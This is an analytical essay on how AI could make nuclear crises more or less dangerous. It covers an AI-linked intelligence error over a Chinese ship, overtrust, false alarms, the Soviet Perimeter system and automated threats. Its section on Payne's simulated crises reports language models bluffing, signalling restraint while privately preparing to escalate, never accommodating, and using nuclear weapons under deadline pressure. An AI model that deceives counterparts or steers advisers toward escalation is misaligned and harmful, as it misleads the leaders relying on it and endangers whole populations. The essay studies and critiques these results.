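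One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". The journalist Sam Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is more measured. It says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and, in the wrong circumstances, possibly a wider conflict. That seems closer to the truth, because several more things would have had to go wrong to cause a nuclear war. If China had a one in ten chance of answering a boarding with force, and the fighting then had a one in a hundred chance of going nuclear, the boarding would have carried a one in a thousand risk of nuclear war. Those odds are guesses, but even a one in a thousand risk is far too high to take over an unchecked cargo list.

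Nobody has confirmed the story on the record. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and a defence official told Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. It is unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built by the government. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN also didn't say what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going. In early October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the report as not independently verified.

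Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), relies on the public reports and refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". The outline of the episode is believable because four people described it and the Pentagon has not denied it, but it is less certain how close the boarding came to happening.

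### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

The analyst's mistake is an example of overtrust, or accepting a machine's answer without enough checking. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models gradually spend less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Overtrust also occurred with earlier automated systems. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border after its software misclassified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time to question the classification.

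Better software can reduce the share of reports that are wrong and still increase the number of wrong reports. Imagine an intelligence staff that writes 1,000 reports a month without AI. If 3 per cent contain a serious error and reviewers catch four fifths of those, six bad reports get through. With AI, the same staff writes 10,000 reports and only 1 per cent contain a serious error, but the reviewers have come to trust the software and catch only half, so 50 bad reports get through. The senators want standards that keep every AI error out of circulated intelligence, which no office could guarantee at that volume. It would be more practical to require that someone check the original source before any report leads to the use of force against a nuclear power.

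AI can also shorten the time leaders have to decide. If one side's software finds and attacks targets in minutes, the other side has to respond as quickly or lose its weapons. Commanders may then let software run their defences, and a skirmish could spread before any political leader hears about it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites work by James Johnson arguing that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that nuclear rivals send each other. Signals take time to work because the other side has to notice, interpret and answer them.

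False warnings are most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. The table shows why, using a hypothetical system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

| Situation | Chance of a real attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Peacetime, with better software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
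| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, with better software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Crisis in which someone may fake a warning | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 33% |

An officer can safely assume that an alarm is false in peacetime, but the same alarm deserves serious attention in a crisis, even though it would still be wrong about one time in eleven. Improving the software makes false alarms rarer but also gives leaders more reason to act on those that remain.

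The last row is where AI could do the most harm. AI makes it easy to produce convincing fakes, such as recordings of a general ordering an attack, satellite images of empty missile garrisons, and radio traffic from units that don't exist. A third country or terrorist group that wants two nuclear powers to fight could use these fakes to provoke them. A state could also accidentally cause a false alarm while trying to protect itself. For example, decoy transmitters meant to hide its missile trucks might look to a nervous rival like an entire missile force preparing to fire.

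Uncrewed forces make it politically easier for governments to take risks, because losing a drone kills no crew. This can make escalation less likely or more likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved an attack in response but then cancelled it, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found that harder to say if a crew had died. But governments may also send drones where they would never send pilots, and the extra encounters can raise the total risk even if each one is less likely to escalate. If a country has four dangerous encounters a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 1 per cent chance of escalating, it should expect 0.04 escalations a year. With drones it might have 60 encounters, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, and should expect 0.06.

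A conventional campaign can also look like preparation for a nuclear strike when the same equipment serves both kinds of war, a problem strategists call entanglement. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If an American commander attacked DF-26 launchers to protect aircraft carriers, Chinese leaders might see an attack on part of their nuclear force.

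AI would make this happen faster. Suppose the United States fought China at the Iran campaign's pace of about 400 strikes a day, and one strike in 20 destroyed a missile launcher. Suppose also that China had 400 launchers, of which 100 were nuclear but looked like the rest. American forces would destroy about 20 launchers a day, five of them nuclear. Within ten days, China would have lost half its nuclear launchers, even though no one in Washington had decided to attack them. China's leaders would have to guess whether the Americans meant to stop there, and they would know that American AI was good at finding launchers.

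### How AI could make a crisis safer

The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that older systems have raised false alarms that people needed extra evidence to catch. In November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the radar sites and satellites, which had detected nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles because sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

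AI could do this kind of checking in seconds. It could compare a satellite warning with radar, seismic sensors, radio traffic and photographs of the supposed launch sites, then show an officer which of them conflicted. For the Chinese ship, a program that traced each claim in the report to a document might have shown that nothing supported the claim about nuclear components. The check helps only if it is independent, because two programs trained on the same data, or given the same faulty report, can give the same wrong answer.

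Faster checking could also give leaders more time to decide. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes. If detecting and assessing the launch takes four minutes and sending an order takes three, a leader has three minutes left. Software that cut detection and assessment to one minute would leave six. The benefit would disappear if the armed forces used the saved minutes to launch earlier, or if the rival moved its submarines closer.

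Missing fewer attacks would help too. A government that trusts its sensors to detect an attack doesn't need to treat every ambiguous signal as one, and it can keep its missile trucks in their garrisons for longer. AI could also predict equipment failures in nuclear forces and identify conventional strikes that a rival might mistake for a nuclear attack.

Warning software is hard to test because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so engineers have to train it on missile tests and simulations. A program could seem reliable for decades only because no attack occurred, as Soviet satellites might have seemed until sunlight at an unusual angle triggered a false alarm. AI therefore seems safer as a way to find reasons for doubting an alarm than as the main source of alarms, since a false alarm could start a war and an error in checking one wastes a little time.

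### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union automated nuclear retaliation further than any other country is known to have done. Soviet leaders feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation, especially after the United States began placing missiles in West Germany in 1983 that they thought could reach Moscow within minutes. They responded with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and became known in the West as the Dead Hand.

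By most accounts Perimeter worked in these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground tremors of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected explosions and the links to the high command had gone dead, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to act.
4. These officers could launch special rockets that flew across the country and broadcast firing orders to the missiles that had survived.

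The nickname is misleading because people still had to make the final decision. Soviet engineers had considered a fully automatic version, but the country did not adopt it.

Such a system makes a surprise attack less attractive. If retaliation depends on a country's leaders and an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of cutting them off, the country has a 40 per cent chance of retaliating. A backup that works nine times out of ten raises that chance to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 94 per cent. The backup can also calm a crisis, because leaders who know that their forces will retaliate even if the leaders are killed have less reason to fire on the first warning and can wait to see whether it is real.

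However, the backup may fire by mistake. Perimeter required several conditions to be met at once, which made a mistaken launch less likely, but a crisis could still produce them all, for example if a warhead went off by accident while communications were down. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret from the United States during the Cold War, so the system could do little to deter an attack.

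Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that states are more likely to use risky forms of automation when they fear for their second-strike capability. Suppose that an accidental nuclear war would be as bad as suffering a surprise attack. For a state with this fear, automatic retaliation might cut the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so the state should accept the system if the yearly chance of an accidental launch is below 1.8 per cent. For a state with well-hidden submarines, the system might cut the chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, so that state should accept it only if the accident risk is below 0.05 per cent, which is 1/36 of the first state's limit.

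If the United States exploited an AI lead to find Chinese or Russian missile trucks with its sensors, the government that owned them would have more reason to hand decisions to software, which would probably be worse than America's. The American public would bear part of the resulting risk. The historical evidence for this is thin, since the Soviet Perimeter system is the main example. A threatened state also has safer but slower options, such as building more submarines.

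In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rules out the fully automatic system that the Soviet engineers considered, but it does little to stop people from trusting AI too much. A president who decides based on a false AI report still controls the decision, and people were in charge at every step of the Chinese ship episode.

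### Do automated threats work better?

A state might also automate its weapons to frighten a rival into giving way. Schelling argued that leaders can make a threat more believable by giving up their ability to back down, which in the auction described at the start would mean making a bid they cannot withdraw. A president who threatens nuclear war over a small country may be bluffing, so the threat is more believable if a machine will carry it out regardless.

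Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments, published in 2025, on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about an imagined crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. The nuclear threat involved an automated launch system in some versions but not in others. Automation could make the threat more credible and people more willing to back down. Payne cites this finding as troubling for crisis stability, since a leader might gain from reducing human control.

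Because Schwartz and Horowitz varied the threat, differences in the answers are good evidence about how automation affects people's first reactions. The members of parliament are also closer to real decision-makers than the students who take part in many such studies. But none of them had intelligence briefings, could consult allies or risked being killed. They also had to accept the description they read, whereas a real government would want proof that the machine existed and that its owner could not switch it off. The owner could hardly prove this without revealing how the system worked, and would have a strong reason to keep a secret off switch.

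The experiments also tested a threat from only one side. If both sides automated their threats, neither could back down after discovering that the other had done the same. A leader persuaded by these results to automate first would have to be very sure that the other side was not doing so too.

### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran simulations in which three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. One country had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

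The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. In every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. It assessed the situation, including its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in the prediction.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

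Both models moved at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's move before choosing its own. They picked actions from 30 descriptions that ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

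The models often bluffed, signalling restraint while preparing to escalate. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. When both sides had built a reputation for doing what they said, conflict sped up, although deterrence theory generally treats credibility as a source of caution. The nuclear taboo, the strong reluctance of governments since 1945 to use nuclear weapons, did not hold the models back from nuclear escalation, though they rarely launched all-out attacks. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

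Deadlines changed the results greatly. Payne's win percentages can be converted back into numbers of games, leaving out the three in which a model played itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

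Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A defence ministry that tested a model without time pressure could therefore misjudge how it would behave in a crisis. But the samples are small. All six of GPT-5.2's wins came in games with deadlines, which would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. That is suggestive, but Payne compared several models under several conditions, so some striking pattern was likely to appear by chance.

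The absence of accommodation in 329 turns is also weaker evidence than the number of turns suggests, because turns in the same game are not independent. The 21 games had 42 sides in total. If 7 per cent of sides would accommodate an opponent at some point, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 42 did.

Some features of the game probably pushed the models towards violence. Accidents could only make an action more extreme. Every game had a winner, decided by a knockout in 86 per cent of games and by the final balance between the two countries in the rest. Real leaders often look for a result that both sides can accept, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over Cuba, when the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. The models also faced no consequences beyond losing the game. Their makers have since released newer versions, which may behave differently.

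So Payne's results are weak evidence of how often a president would choose nuclear war, but better evidence of the kind of advice a president might get from a model. Two earlier studies that Payne discusses had broadly similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and changes in how the scenario was presented strongly affected them. This comparison is especially useful because Payne's tournament had no human baseline.

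AI that advises leaders is also a more realistic worry than AI that replaces them. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. It is unclear from the hint what the software did there, and it may have been routine paperwork. But if a model that rarely suggests concessions drafts the list of options, and tired officials accept it without much thought, the president may never see the compromise that would have ended the crisis.

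### Which side can afford the extra risk?

Mistakes by AI make it riskier to stand firm in a dispute. In the earlier auction example, the large state could accept about a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war and the small one 33 per cent. Suppose that unreliable software on both sides adds one percentage point to the risk of any confrontation, whatever the leaders intend. This uses up about half of the large state's limit before it makes any threat. If the software added two points, the large state should not enter the dispute, while the small state would hardly be affected.

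Extra accidental risk therefore tends to favour the side that cares more about the dispute, and the country leading in AI will often be the one that cares less. The United States might have better drones, sensors and models than North Korea or Russia and still be able to press fewer demands than before. A state that cared ten times as much, with a limit of about 17 per cent, could accept more risk.

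The risk also accumulates over repeated confrontations. A leader that used its advantage to force 20 confrontations, each with a 1 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war, would face an 18 per cent chance of at least one such war. It would learn very little about the danger from winning the first several, because ten confrontations in a row would pass without an accidental nuclear war about 90 per cent of the time.

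The leader can reduce its own share of the risk by choosing where to use AI. An engineering model that designs a cheaper missile isn't used to identify a ship's cargo during a crisis, and engineers have months to catch its errors. When a chatbot supplies intelligence to a boarding party, its users have hours at most to catch a mistake. The leader has much less control over the rival's software, and if the cheaper missile makes the rival fear for its nuclear forces, the rival may rely on that software more.
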